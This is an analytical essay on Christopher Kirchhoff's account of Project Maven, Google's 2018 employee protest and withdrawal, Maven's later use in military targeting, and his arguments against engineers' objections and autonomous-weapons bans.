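# Christopher Kirchhoff on Project Maven, Google's Withdrawal and Engineers' Objections to Military AI

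## Kirchhoff, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office and the 2018 Google protest

Christopher Kirchhoff is an American former national security official who helped lead the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, which works to bring commercial technology into the military. He and Raj Shah, a former director of the DIU, wrote *Unit X* (2024), a history of the office. Kirchhoff has also commented on the 2018 protest at Google, where thousands of employees objected to the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied machine learning to military imagery, starting with drone video. Google let its contract expire. Most of Kirchhoff's known statements on the matter are from mid-2024. He holds that engineers should have a say in how armed forces use their work, but that their objections are no reason to stop the work.

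### Kirchhoff and Shah

Kirchhoff worked in government policy before joining the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office in 2016. According to *Inside Unit X* (2024), a profile from Gates Cambridge, the scholarship program that supported his graduate study, he was a strategist on President Obama's National Security Council and civilian assistant to General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the Silicon Valley office, he led 67 civilians and service members on more than 100 pilot projects.

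Kirchhoff described some of this in ChinaTalk's *The Pentagon's Innovation Insurgents*, an interview recorded on July 3, 2024. On a trip he had organized to Google, General Dempsey took an unplanned 15-minute ride in a self-driving Prius. When Dempsey returned, he asked what the hardware cost, and the engineers said about $3,000. Later in the interview, Kirchhoff recalled, "I used to get an email before every US drone strike." He offered this as an example of what the job does to people, not as an argument about Maven, but it puts him closer to drone warfare than most procurement officials would be.

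After leaving government, Kirchhoff worked for Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. Conger and Cameron, in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, reported that Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group whose members advised on Maven. Schmidt was executive chairman of Google's parent company until early 2018. In spring 2024 Kirchhoff held a short policy residency at the AI company Anthropic, where he worked on national security questions, some of them with its Frontier Red Team, a safety group.

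Shah has a more direct interest, because his firm stands to gain if the Pentagon buys more from start-ups. According to Simon & Schuster's *Raj M. Shah*, he is a former F-16 pilot and technology entrepreneur who is now managing partner of Shield Capital, which invests in technologies with both commercial and national security uses. He and Kirchhoff wrote a book together and share most of its argument, but what one says in an interview is not necessarily the other's view.

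### Why the office existed

Kirchhoff traces the reasoning behind DIU to a 2001 article by Ashton Carter, then a professor, who later set up DIU as Secretary of Defense. Kirchhoff does not name the article. It is probably Carter's *Keeping America's Military Edge* (2001), published in *Foreign Affairs*, but it could also be *Keeping the Technological Edge* (2001), a book chapter by Carter, Lettre and Smith. Carter had given senators an earlier version of the argument in *The Perils of Complacency* (2000).

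Carter began with research budgets. In 1980 the West spent about $240 billion on research and development, in 2000 dollars, and the Pentagon contributed about $40 billion, or one-sixth. By 2000 the total had grown to $360 billion and the Pentagon's share had halved to one-twelfth, or about $30 billion. During the Cold War the United States had relied on technology that its opponents could not get. By 2000 militarily important technology increasingly came from global companies for which the American military was a small customer, and opponents could buy much of it too. Carter therefore argued that the advantage would go to whoever absorbed commercial technology fastest. The Pentagon was poorly placed to do this. Its purchasing rules filled a volume as thick as a big-city telephone book, IBM and Ford had left the defense market, and newer technology companies had shown little interest in entering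 it.

Carter opened the office in 2015 as DIUx, the "x" standing for "experimental". The first version struggled, and in 2016 he brought in Shah and Kirchhoff to restart it. They asked for his personal backing and for what they called waiver authority. If a Pentagon policy (not a law) blocked their work, they could ask the official in charge of that policy to waive it. The official had 14 days to deal with the request, and a refusal went straight to Carter. A colleague, Lauren Dailey, then found a sentence in a newly passed defense act that let the Pentagon turn a successful pilot project directly into a production contract. Before that, a start-up could win a pilot project and have no route from there to a sale.

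Kirchhoff recalled that on their second day, the office's new leaders learned that Congress had cut its entire budget. The office survived, partly because the investor Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argued for it over dinner with Carter's successor, James Mattis. Axios' *Saving a key bridge between Pentagon, Silicon Valley from the axe* describes the episode. By 2024 Congress had written DIU into law and given it just under a billion dollars. Estimates of how much buying it has made possible differ. In the same month, Gates Cambridge credited its contracting route with $39 billion of technology and Axios put the figure at $70 billion.

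A military that buys this way depends on people it does not employ. An engineer who joined a missile maker in 1980 knew the military was the customer, but an engineer at Google may have joined to work on search or maps, and can find another job fairly easily. The Pentagon would also struggle to hire replacements itself. Kirchhoff told ChinaTalk that DIU had to persuade AI engineers to take a 50 percent pay cut, even after it broke "or nearly broke all the rules in the book" to pay them more.

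The companies Carter described in 2001 were reluctant for commercial reasons, because the defense market was slow and awkward. DIU's waivers and quick contracts were a sensible response to that, but they don't address engineers' objections to the Pentagon as a customer. At Google in 2018, staff resisted a contract that executives wanted.

### What Maven's software did

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Maven by memo in April 2017 to deal with a glut of video, most of which went unwatched. Gregory Allen (2017), a defense analyst, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a single drone of the relevant types produced many terabytes of data a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet.

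Maven's answer was computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images. The process had four steps.

1. People label frames. Someone looks at a still from the video and marks what is in it: this is a car, this is a building, this is a person, as the reporter Kate Conger explained to PBS News Hour. Maven's first training sets took more than 150,000 images, and the team hoped for a million by the end of January 2018. It needed so many because the same truck looks different from another altitude or angle, or at another resolution.
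2. Engineers train a model on the labels. The model, a neural network, guesses what a frame contains, and the training program adjusts the network's internal values to bring the guess closer to the label. After enough rounds the model can recognize objects in frames that nobody has labeled. The Pentagon had no computers fit for this, so Maven built its own clusters of graphics processors.
3. The model runs on new video and flags what it recognizes. The initial list had 38 classes of objects, chosen with the war against the Islamic State in mind.
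4. An analyst checks the flags. Analysts also told the developers where early versions went wrong, and the developers revised them.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's July 2017 article *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said the aim was for one analyst to eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Accounts of Maven differ on whether the analysts' findings served to protect troops or to help choose whom to strike.

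The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017. They were probably not Google's, since the company had signed on only that September, and an internal Google timeline later obtained by The Intercept listed June 2018 as the start of testing by Air Force analysts.

Maven answered to the undersecretary of defense for intelligence, not to DIU. Allen credits DIU with helping the team attract AI talent from outside the usual contractors, and Pellerin, writing for the Pentagon, lists the office among the sponsors of an October 2017 event where Maven's leaders met more than 100 companies. Kirchhoff may have had little to do with any of this. He told ChinaTalk that he left DIU in 2017 "when the Obama administration stepped down", which, taken literally, means January, three months before Maven existed. Even if he left later that year, he was gone before the protest, so he comments on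 events inside Google as a well-connected outsider, not a witness.

### The protest and the withdrawal

Google's involvement was secret at first. The company worked through a contractor in Virginia, ECS Federal, under terms that barred press releases unless both sides consented. In late February 2018 word spread on an internal mailing list, and on March 6 Conger and Cameron broke the story in Gizmodo. A Google spokesperson told them the company was supplying open-source machine-learning tools for use on unclassified data, and that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

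The employees responded with a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. More than 3,100 of them, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed it by April 4, when Shane and Wakabayashi's *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (2018) made it public in the New York Times. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote (quoted in eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project*, 2018). They wanted Google to cancel Maven, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also argued that the project would damage Google's brand and make it harder to recruit.

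By mid-May the letter had nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen employees were resigning. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Some of the employees objected to AI in drone warfare, others to military work of any kind, and several complained that executives had stopped listening. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

Meanwhile, the size of the contract became an issue. Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, had told staff it was worth "only" $9 million. On May 31, The Intercept published *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). In one of the emails, from September 2017, a member of Google's defense sales team put the total deal at $25 to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. The same email gave a budget of $250 million a year as the program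 grew. The Intercept read this as revenue Google expected for itself, but the wording fits the Pentagon's total spending on Maven at least as well. The New York Times read it that way in a report that the Bend Bulletin ran as *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018).

The $15 million was trivial for a company with $110 billion in revenue. The sales team cared more about what might follow. They tied Maven to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and called the faster security certification that came with the project "priceless".

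Greene told cloud staff on Friday, June 1, that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" and the existing contract would end in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The letter had demanded that Google cancel the contract, but Google kept working on it for nine more months. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), posted on June 7, Greene wrote that Google Cloud "honors its contracts".

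The same day, Google published its AI Principles, which set out seven general objectives and four kinds of application it would not pursue. Two of these were weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google dropped both pledges in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

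Google's AI principles were narrower than the ban on warfare technology that the employees had asked for. Software that labels cars in drone video is not obviously a weapon, and its principal purpose is debatable. Google's decision to leave Maven was separate and applied only to that contract. Greene wrote that Google would fulfill the rest of the contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles", so the company evidently did not think the principles ruled out such work altogether.

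Google also kept its other dealings with the military. In the principles, it named cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as areas where work would continue. When Greene announced the end of Google's work on Maven, sources told The Intercept (2018) that the company had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts.

Google also did not cut every tie to Maven. In 2019 The Intercept obtained an email about the handover from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Walker wrote that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the image-recognition work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, without Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

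## What Kirchhoff says Project Maven was, and what the record shows

Kirchhoff's fullest known account of Maven comes from a July 2024 Lawfare podcast, Goldsmith, Kirchhoff and Patja's *Christopher Kirchhoff on How the Pentagon and Silicon Valley Are Transforming*. The host, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, asked how DIU had overcome the distrust that Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance had left in Silicon Valley. Kirchhoff said this had taken longer than fixing the contracts, and brought up the Google protest. He called Maven "a project that we were helping move forward". By his account, some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter because they were upset at allegations that "weren't the whole story". He said the first headline had put Google in an offensive drone program, but Maven was really an experiment to find out whether algorithms could label surveillance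 footage "used for force protection and defense not offense".

Force protection means keeping one's own troops and bases from harm, for example by watching the roads around a camp for people laying bombs.

Kirchhoff also placed the protest in DIU's second year. The office opened in 2015 and the protest came in 2018, so he was off by a year. He was probably counting from 2016, when he and Shah took over. Earlier in the interview he said "we founded the office in 2016", although he had dated it to 2015 in *A Requiem for Defense Innovation?* (2023), his chapter in a Hoover Institution volume. Software produced the Lawfare transcript, which misspells the drone maker Anduril as "Anderol", so its wording may not be exact.

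The headline he objected to was probably The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting* (2018). Gizmodo's headline on the same day mentioned only "AI for Drones". Employees had started arguing about Maven internally before the press knew of it, so their complaints did not depend on either headline. C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) quotes Conger and Cameron, who wrote that some employees were outraged at Google helping with "surveillance technology involved in drone operations". That is close to Kirchhoff's own description of the project, so those employees objected to Maven even though they understood what it did.

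### DIU's part in the project

"Helping" fairly describes DIU's supporting role in recruitment and outreach. Shah has also said that he attended some of the team's meetings. In his 2023 chapter, Kirchhoff described Maven's team as one of several "innovation cells" inspired by DIU and its sister offices. He credited these cells as a group with "stunning successes" in technology ready for deployment, a grander description than "experiment," the word used a year later.

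According to Axios, *Unit X* describes a 2017 field trial in which Marines in Kandahar, Afghanistan, used a part of Maven called Gorgon Stare. This was a drone carrying 368 cameras that together captured 1.8 billion pixels per second, with 240 Nvidia chips to process the images. Such a system could help guards protect a base or analysts follow someone home. *Unit X* also mentions the revolt at Google, but Bilal's 2025 review faults the book for giving uneasy engineers no real voice.

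### What Google supplied and what the Pentagon wanted

Whether Maven was "defense not offense" depends on whether "Maven" means the software Google supplied, the program the Pentagon intended, or the system the military eventually had.

Kirchhoff's description fits Google's software best, and it resembles the company's claim of "non-offensive uses only". According to Allen, outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Counting cars in drone video was such a problem.

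The same labels serve both purposes. After a roadside bomb went off in Iraq, Allen wrote, analysts could rewind the drone video to see who had planted it, where they came from and where they went. That information can protect the next convoy, but it can also lead to a strike on the bomber's house. Allen admired Maven, but he pointed out that drone footage can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be a lawful target. Google could describe its code as non-offensive, but the Pentagon decided how to use the output.

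The leaked Google emails don't settle the matter, because they concern money. The figure of $250 million a year suggests that the sales team expected Maven to become much larger than it was (Allen put its price at about $70 million in December 2017), but the emails don't show whether the growth would come from protecting troops or from finding targets.

Robert Work founded the project on April 26, 2017, with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, which is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Work wanted to turn the Pentagon's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the processing of drone video "in support of the Defeat-ISIS campaign". The team would start with software that detected and classified objects and raised alerts and, if that went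 well, apply similar technology to other areas of defense intelligence. Work also told the team to build its algorithms into established military programs in 90-day sprints.

Kirchhoff is right that labeling footage came first. But the words "force protection" do not appear in the memo, and the campaign against the Islamic State aimed to destroy an enemy, largely from the air. Intelligence for that campaign would sometimes have protected American troops and sometimes helped to choose targets, and Work did not limit Maven to either use. "Experiment" also understates the project, since Work ordered the team to field the technology from the start. Three months later Colonel Cukor, who led the team, told a conference that people and computers would together "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", as the U.S. Department of Defense reported at the time.

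The reporter Katrina Manson goes further in her history of the program, *Project Maven* (2026), for which she spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that people said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but she believes she can trace "quite robustly" that targeting was the intention. Work told her that for him AI had always been about two kinds of autonomy. "Autonomy at rest" was software that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons, a process that could eventually become automatic, and "autonomy on the move" was robots and drones at the front. According to Manson, even at the beginning the team was trying to put AI on drones themselves, and perhaps on missiles.

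Cukor also wanted more from Google than labels. Besides the algorithms, he hoped for what Manson describes as a kind of "Google Earth for war", a map on which AI would find coordinates and attach intelligence to them. He first tried DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which didn't reply. He then tried Google Brain, its research group in California, also without success. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the work.

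Manson's account calls for some caution. Work and Cukor spoke to her years later, when Maven had become a celebrated targeting system, and people who start a successful program tend to remember intending what it became. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, also wonders whether military sources sometimes gave her a selective view. Outsiders can't easily check, because Maven's budget is classified and the program has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Still, what Work told Manson is consistent with his memo, and neither supports the claim that the program was confined to defense. The Intercept's headline may have overstated what Google's code could do in March 2018, but it was closer to the Pentagon's aim than Kirchhoff's description is.

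Kirchhoff doesn't generally avoid the word "offensive". In Conversations with Tyler's *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War* (2024), recorded two weeks after the Lawfare episode came out, he said DIU's own drone unit had experimented in 2017 with "both offensive and defensive uses". He seems more likely to have been repeating how people described Maven at the time than hiding something he found embarrassing.

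### What Maven became

Maven's early software was poor. Its leaders chose Somalia for a first deployment at the end of 2017, partly because a failure there would attract less attention. The algorithm examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered as it recognized an object in one frame and missed it in the next. It also flagged everything. The special operators found this distracting and disconnected the software. Maven then sent someone who knew the work of watching drone video, and he persuaded them to try again. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob might cover a weapon on the person's shoulder.

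The breakthrough came during a live American raid, when an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human analysts had missed. This is about the best evidence for Kirchhoff's description, because the warning may have saved American soldiers, although those soldiers were attacking at the time. Kraus says the detections were still wrong more than half the time.

In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Google's algorithms supported the work there until the company's contract ended in 2019. The Maven team kept using them, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

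When Google decided to leave, Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose business with the Pentagon was then shrinking. Palantir built the map-like display he had wanted from Google, which became Maven Smart System, the software people now usually mean by "Maven". The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to find Russian positions and passed them to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a name that avoided implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. The corps passed on 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

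Humans still approve each strike, but they do less of the work before it. Manson told Hendrix that the people developing Maven Smart System had counted six points at which a human took part in a decision that could end in a strike. Computers had replaced the human at three of those points, and the human's role was becoming supervisory at another. These figures come from her reporting in 2023 and 2024. One officer described going through the software's suggestions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who had commanded the corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that military leaders credit Maven with greatly cutting the time needed to identify and strike targets.

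Much of this had happened by the time Kirchhoff spoke to Goldsmith, so his "defense not offense" can only describe the program's early days. He knew about work of this kind, having written approvingly in 2023 that Palantir was "driving a new digital kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) in Ukraine, though he did not connect this with Maven.

According to Kraus, Maven's software reportedly supported both the capture of Venezuela's president and the American war against Iran in the first half of 2026. U.S. Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East, said it had hit 1,000 targets in Iran within the first 24 hours, and by early April the total was about 12,000. Manson cautioned that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI", since the United States can strike many targets without it. Central Command said it was using several AI tools, which had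 cut some tasks from days or hours to seconds. It did not name Maven, but Manson reported that Maven Smart System was one of the tools and that it ran computer vision and large language models, including Anthropic's Claude.

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing American officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI could both have contributed. An old record could mislead a human planner working without AI, and an operator who trusted the software too much might not notice that the record was old. The Pentagon had not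 released its findings by November 26, so for now the strike is weak evidence for or against Maven.

The memo and the founders' recollections are better evidence of Maven's original purpose than its later use is. Later use does not by itself prove what the founders intended in 2017 or what Google agreed to in its contract, because a program can change a lot in eight years. A different company built the targeting software, the Army began testing it for that purpose a year after Google had left, and the war in Ukraine gave the military a reason to expand it that did not exist in 2018.

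But the protesters also feared that labeling software would end up helping the military kill people, whatever Google said about its purpose. That fear was a prediction, so later events are the right test of it. Google lost control of its algorithms when the contract ended, and even before then it depended on the Pentagon to keep the uses non-offensive. Manson told Hendrix that no supplier can fully see how the military uses its tools on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

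### Who objected

Shah has given a different reason for taking the protest lightly. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Silicon Valley and the Future of Warfare*, a podcast with both authors, he said that at the Maven meetings he attended, he could pick out the government staff by their short haircuts and tucked-in shirts. He said the engineers were Indian and Chinese immigrants and "they loved it". He called the protesters "totally unrelated" people and a "vocal minority".

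Shah was in the room, so he is a good witness to its mood. But he did not say which company the engineers worked for, and Maven used Microsoft and several start-ups as well as Google. An engineer who had refused to work on Maven would not have been at the meeting, and one with doubts might not have shared them in front of the customer.

Most of the protesters probably had nothing to do with Maven, since Google had kept the contract quiet and few employees could have worked on it. But the protesters were asking what their company should build, and an engineer can have a view on that without working on the project. They were a minority in a workforce of tens of thousands, but they included senior engineers, and some employees felt strongly enough to resign. Employees who did not sign did not necessarily support the project.

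Kirchhoff and Shah differ more than their shared book would suggest on why Silicon Valley was reluctant to work with the Pentagon. Shah said on the same podcast that the reluctance "wasn't philosophical, it was business". Kirchhoff told Goldsmith that DIU had faced a business problem with investors and a separate, "ideological" one with engineers, some of whom had a deep aversion to the military. He described the Google employees as people who had come to Silicon Valley to make the world better and had never expected to work on anything that would make it more lethal. Kirchhoff's account fits what happened at Google better, since its executives wanted the business but gave up the contract after their staff objected.

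## How Kirchhoff answers the engineers' ethical objections

Kirchhoff called the engineers' aversion to the military "ideological", but the people who objected to Maven gave reasons. Google's employees gave theirs briefly in their letter to Pichai, which IT-Online (2018) printed. Academics went further in the *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, published that May by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who want limits on military robots. By June 25 it had 1,179 signatures. The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and someone who listed their job as senior imagery analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, close to the job that Maven's software was supposed to make easier.

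### What the objectors argued

Diane Greene had assured Google's staff that the software would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The employees replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They also rejected the defense that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties."

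The academics were more specific, objecting that Google might be assisting "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people because surveillance from a distance makes it seem probable that they are militants, without knowing what they have done. Critics had accused the United States of counting any adult man as a militant. If the rule for choosing targets is bad, software that recognizes people more accurately only helps the military apply it, so the academics wrote that better algorithms could not solve the problem. Accuracy still matters, since an analyst who mistakes one truck for another can also get civilians killed.

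The academics also expected that once commanders trusted the software, they would be tempted to reduce human review or drop it. Their letter cited a report that the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on drones themselves, including armed ones, and it described drones that kill without supervision as "just a short step away". The academics were roughly right that the human role would shrink, but it has shrunk more slowly than they feared. Eight years later, people still approve Maven's strikes, though software has taken over several of the steps before approval. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses fully autonomous weapons that are already in testing, but the Pentagon might have built those without Maven.

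Surveillance alone could cause some of the harm, even without a strike. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google over Maven in 2018, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that the system was meant to track everyone in an area in close to real time. An analyst could click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' dealings. She pointed to a 2012 report on Pakistan, *Living Under Drones*, which described people who were afraid to send their children to school or go to funerals when drones were around. Documents obtained by The Intercept (2019) support her account of the design, describing officials being able to "click on a building and see everything associated with it".

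The argument about users' trust is less convincing. Google holds the emails, photographs and location data of people all over the world, and the academics feared that it might combine them with military surveillance. But they raised this only as a possibility, and Maven's images came from military drones. Their argument about Google's accountability is stronger, because a company with users in most countries was helping one country's military watch people in others, and had started without any public debate.

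Not everyone whose work went into Maven had agreed to it. In late 2017, Laura Nolan was the technical lead of a team that ran part of Google's cloud infrastructure. A colleague told her that her team would have to help with a very large project: data centers cut off from outside networks so that Google could process classified information. When she asked why, he said it was for Maven. Nolan was therefore connected to the project, although Shah has called the protesters "totally unrelated" people.

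The people who labeled the training images knew even less. In October 2017 Google sent imagery to CrowdFlower, a company that splits labeling work into small tasks for online workers. An account executive there told The Intercept that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military, which was normal on the platform. Google held debates with speakers for and against Maven, as Gizmodo reported, but only after it had signed the contract. Its staff raised a similar complaint in a 2026 letter, warning that classified uses of their AI could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to The Next Web.

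### How Kirchhoff speaks of the objectors

In interviews, Kirchhoff spoke sympathetically of Google's employees to Goldsmith and told Tyler Cowen, host of Conversations with Tyler, that the human rights community's arguments "should be listened to".

The book may be harsher. Bilal, a researcher at a security institute in Islamabad, says that on page 117 it dismisses ethically concerned engineers as "hopelessly naïve", and that this "dodges the real debate" about autonomous weapons and the technology industry's part in war. But page 117 may instead be describing the Pentagon's attitude, since Bilal says in the same review that Pentagon leaders saw the engineers as naive, while the engineers saw the Pentagon as backward and "morally shady". If Bilal is right that the book itself dismisses the engineers, either Shah or Kirchhoff could have written the phrase, though it sounds more like Shah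 than like Kirchhoff in his interviews.

Elsewhere the book is neutral about the objections. A passage quoted by Gerstell in *"Hacking" the Pentagon to Unclog its Technological Arteries* says that many engineers had "deep moral objections to creating products that might be used to kill people". It lists these objections, after slow contracts and abandoned products, among the reasons Silicon Valley and the Pentagon had stopped talking. The passage presents them as an obstacle for DIU to overcome and doesn't discuss whether they are correct.

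### The argument against holding back

Kirchhoff came closest to raising that question when Cowen asked him in their interview whether the United States had any choice but to try to win an AI arms race. Kirchhoff answered by discussing Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty against autonomous weapons. He traced it to Human Rights Watch and to a group of computer scientists led in part by Stuart Russell. He did not mention Google in this answer, but it is fair to apply it to Google's engineers, because the academics had asked Google to support such a treaty and Laura Nolan joined the campaign after she left the company.

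His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Autonomous weapons are "here to stay", and rivals will build them whatever the United States does.
2. A country can check whether a rival has given up nuclear weapons, because they require specialized technology. It can do this "a little bit" with chemical and biological weapons, and not at all with software.
3. When both sides have the same technology, the balance can keep the peace. Nuclear weapons, he said, have made war between great powers less common.
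4. A country that holds back therefore disarms alone, and "you're going to lose".

Kirchhoff's criticism of Russell concerned the third step. He had sat in on a couple of meetings with Russell at the White House, and said that although he greatly respected him as a technologist, Russell argued "without any sense of the literature on strategic stability", which studies the conditions that give rival states little reason to start a war. Kirchhoff's recollection of a few meetings is weak evidence of what Russell knew or thought.

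Kirchhoff's strongest point is about verification. An inspector can count drones, but a drone with a human pilot and a drone that picks its own targets can be the same machine running different software. He told Cowen that Ukrainian workshops change their drones' algorithms overnight to get around Russian jamming, so an inspection could be out of date the next day.

However, the campaign was asking for a treaty that would bind every country, not for unilateral disarmament. Kirchhoff could reply that a treaty nobody can verify binds only honest countries. The history of biological weapons supports both sides. The 1972 convention has no inspection system, and most countries joined it anyway, but the Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons program. Laura Nolan argues that norms can work without full compliance, as the one against using nuclear weapons has. In 2018, 26 countries,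 including China, said they would support some kind of ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*, though they gave up little by saying so. Kirchhoff's argument is a good reason not to rely on a treaty, but it is weaker as a reason not to seek one.

The argument from parity is harder to defend. Cowen objected that nuclear weapons might make wars rarer but worse, and Kirchhoff accepted that nobody would want everyone to have them. He also spoke of a consensus among scholars, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argued for years against Kenneth Waltz that the spread of nuclear weapons makes disaster more likely.

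Kirchhoff's own view of AI is a bigger problem for the comparison. At the end of the same interview, he said AI is "not at all like nuclear". A country either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas AI will spread through the commercial economy, and the gap between two countries will be more like the gap between an iPhone 15 and an iPhone 12. Nuclear weapons discourage war because each side expects the other to survive an attack and destroy it in return, a threat that a somewhat better drone doesn't pose. He also called drones "primarily offensive dominant", and scholars of strategic stability generally regard weapons that favor the attacker as dangerous because they give each side a reason to strike first.

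In his defense, Kirchhoff said only that parity "sometimes" stabilizes. He was also hopeful because AI improves gradually, which he expected would give countries time to adjust and prevent any sudden advantage that might tempt one of them to start a war. That is plausible, but it weakens the warning about losing. If the gaps are small, a country risks less by testing a weapon for longer or refusing some uses of it. Small gaps might still add up across an army, though, and Kirchhoff thought a year's difference in AI could matter on the battlefield.

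Others doubt that AI decides wars at all. Responsible Statecraft's *Big tech isn't gonna solve our problems*, a critical review of *Unit X*, calls the claims for AI weapons unproven. The host of ChinaTalk read Kirchhoff a remark by Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, that Ukraine was holding its own through "hardcore production of really serious weaponry" rather than AI. Kirchhoff replied that new combat power would come from combining the two, a more modest claim than the one he made to Cowen.

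Kirchhoff also used Ukraine to illustrate the harm that restraint would have done. If Russell's group had managed to pause military development of AI, he said, "we would be even more imperiled in Ukraine today". AI, including Maven, has certainly helped Ukraine. But the campaign wanted to ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and such a ban would still allow software that finds a tank for a person to attack. Kirchhoff also mentioned that Russian drones had destroyed a quarter of the 31 Abrams tanks that the United States gave Ukraine, but he did not say that those drones chose their own targets. The Ukraine example works better against the Google employees, who wanted the company never to build "warfare technology" for anyone. That policy would have ruled out helping an invaded country.

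### One company's refusal

Kirchhoff was talking about a country giving up a class of weapons, but Google gave up one contract, and Maven continued without the company. A country can stay armed while some of its engineers decline to help, just as it can have an army and still excuse conscientious objectors.

The best reply is to ask what would happen if every company declined, as some people wanted. In April 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition launched a petition calling on the whole industry to refuse Pentagon work, according to Collective Action in Tech. Workers at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Kirchhoff told Goldsmith that AI was developing "purely" in the commercial world, so a refusal by the entire industry would have come close to the disarmament he feared. That didn't happen, and it was unlikely in 2018 because Palantir and others were eager for the business.

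Laura Nolan had a reason to refuse the work even if someone else would always do it. She granted that no individual can stop a large corporation, but said, "I have the power to walk away and not contribute to it." Kirchhoff's argument doesn't answer her objection, because she never claimed that her leaving would change the military balance.

Kirchhoff's argument also barely addresses targeted killing. Neither the campaign against the Islamic State nor Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, involved a balance between great powers that American restraint could have upset. A defender of Maven might say that the Pentagon needed to learn on such cases before it faced China, which is a reason to build the software but doesn't settle whom the military may strike with it, how sure it has to be, or who checks. An engineer could therefore accept all four of Kirchhoff's steps and still refuse to work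 on signature strikes.

### Ethical work and deterrence

Kirchhoff addressed the engineers more directly in the Goldsmith interview. He said part of DIU's job was to convince them that working with the military "can be done in ethical and moral ways" and advances values important to everyone. This is a reasonable answer to engineers who opposed all military work, but it is less useful to those with doubts about a particular project, because he did not say which work would be unethical.

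Kirchhoff may think the government should decide this. When Cowen asked about restricting powerful AI that has both civilian and military uses, he said that officials with different kinds of expertise would have to fight it out in the White House Situation Room. An elected government has a better claim than Google's staff to set military policy. But voters could hardly judge Maven while its contracts were secret, and an engineer who declines to take part does not set policy for anyone else.

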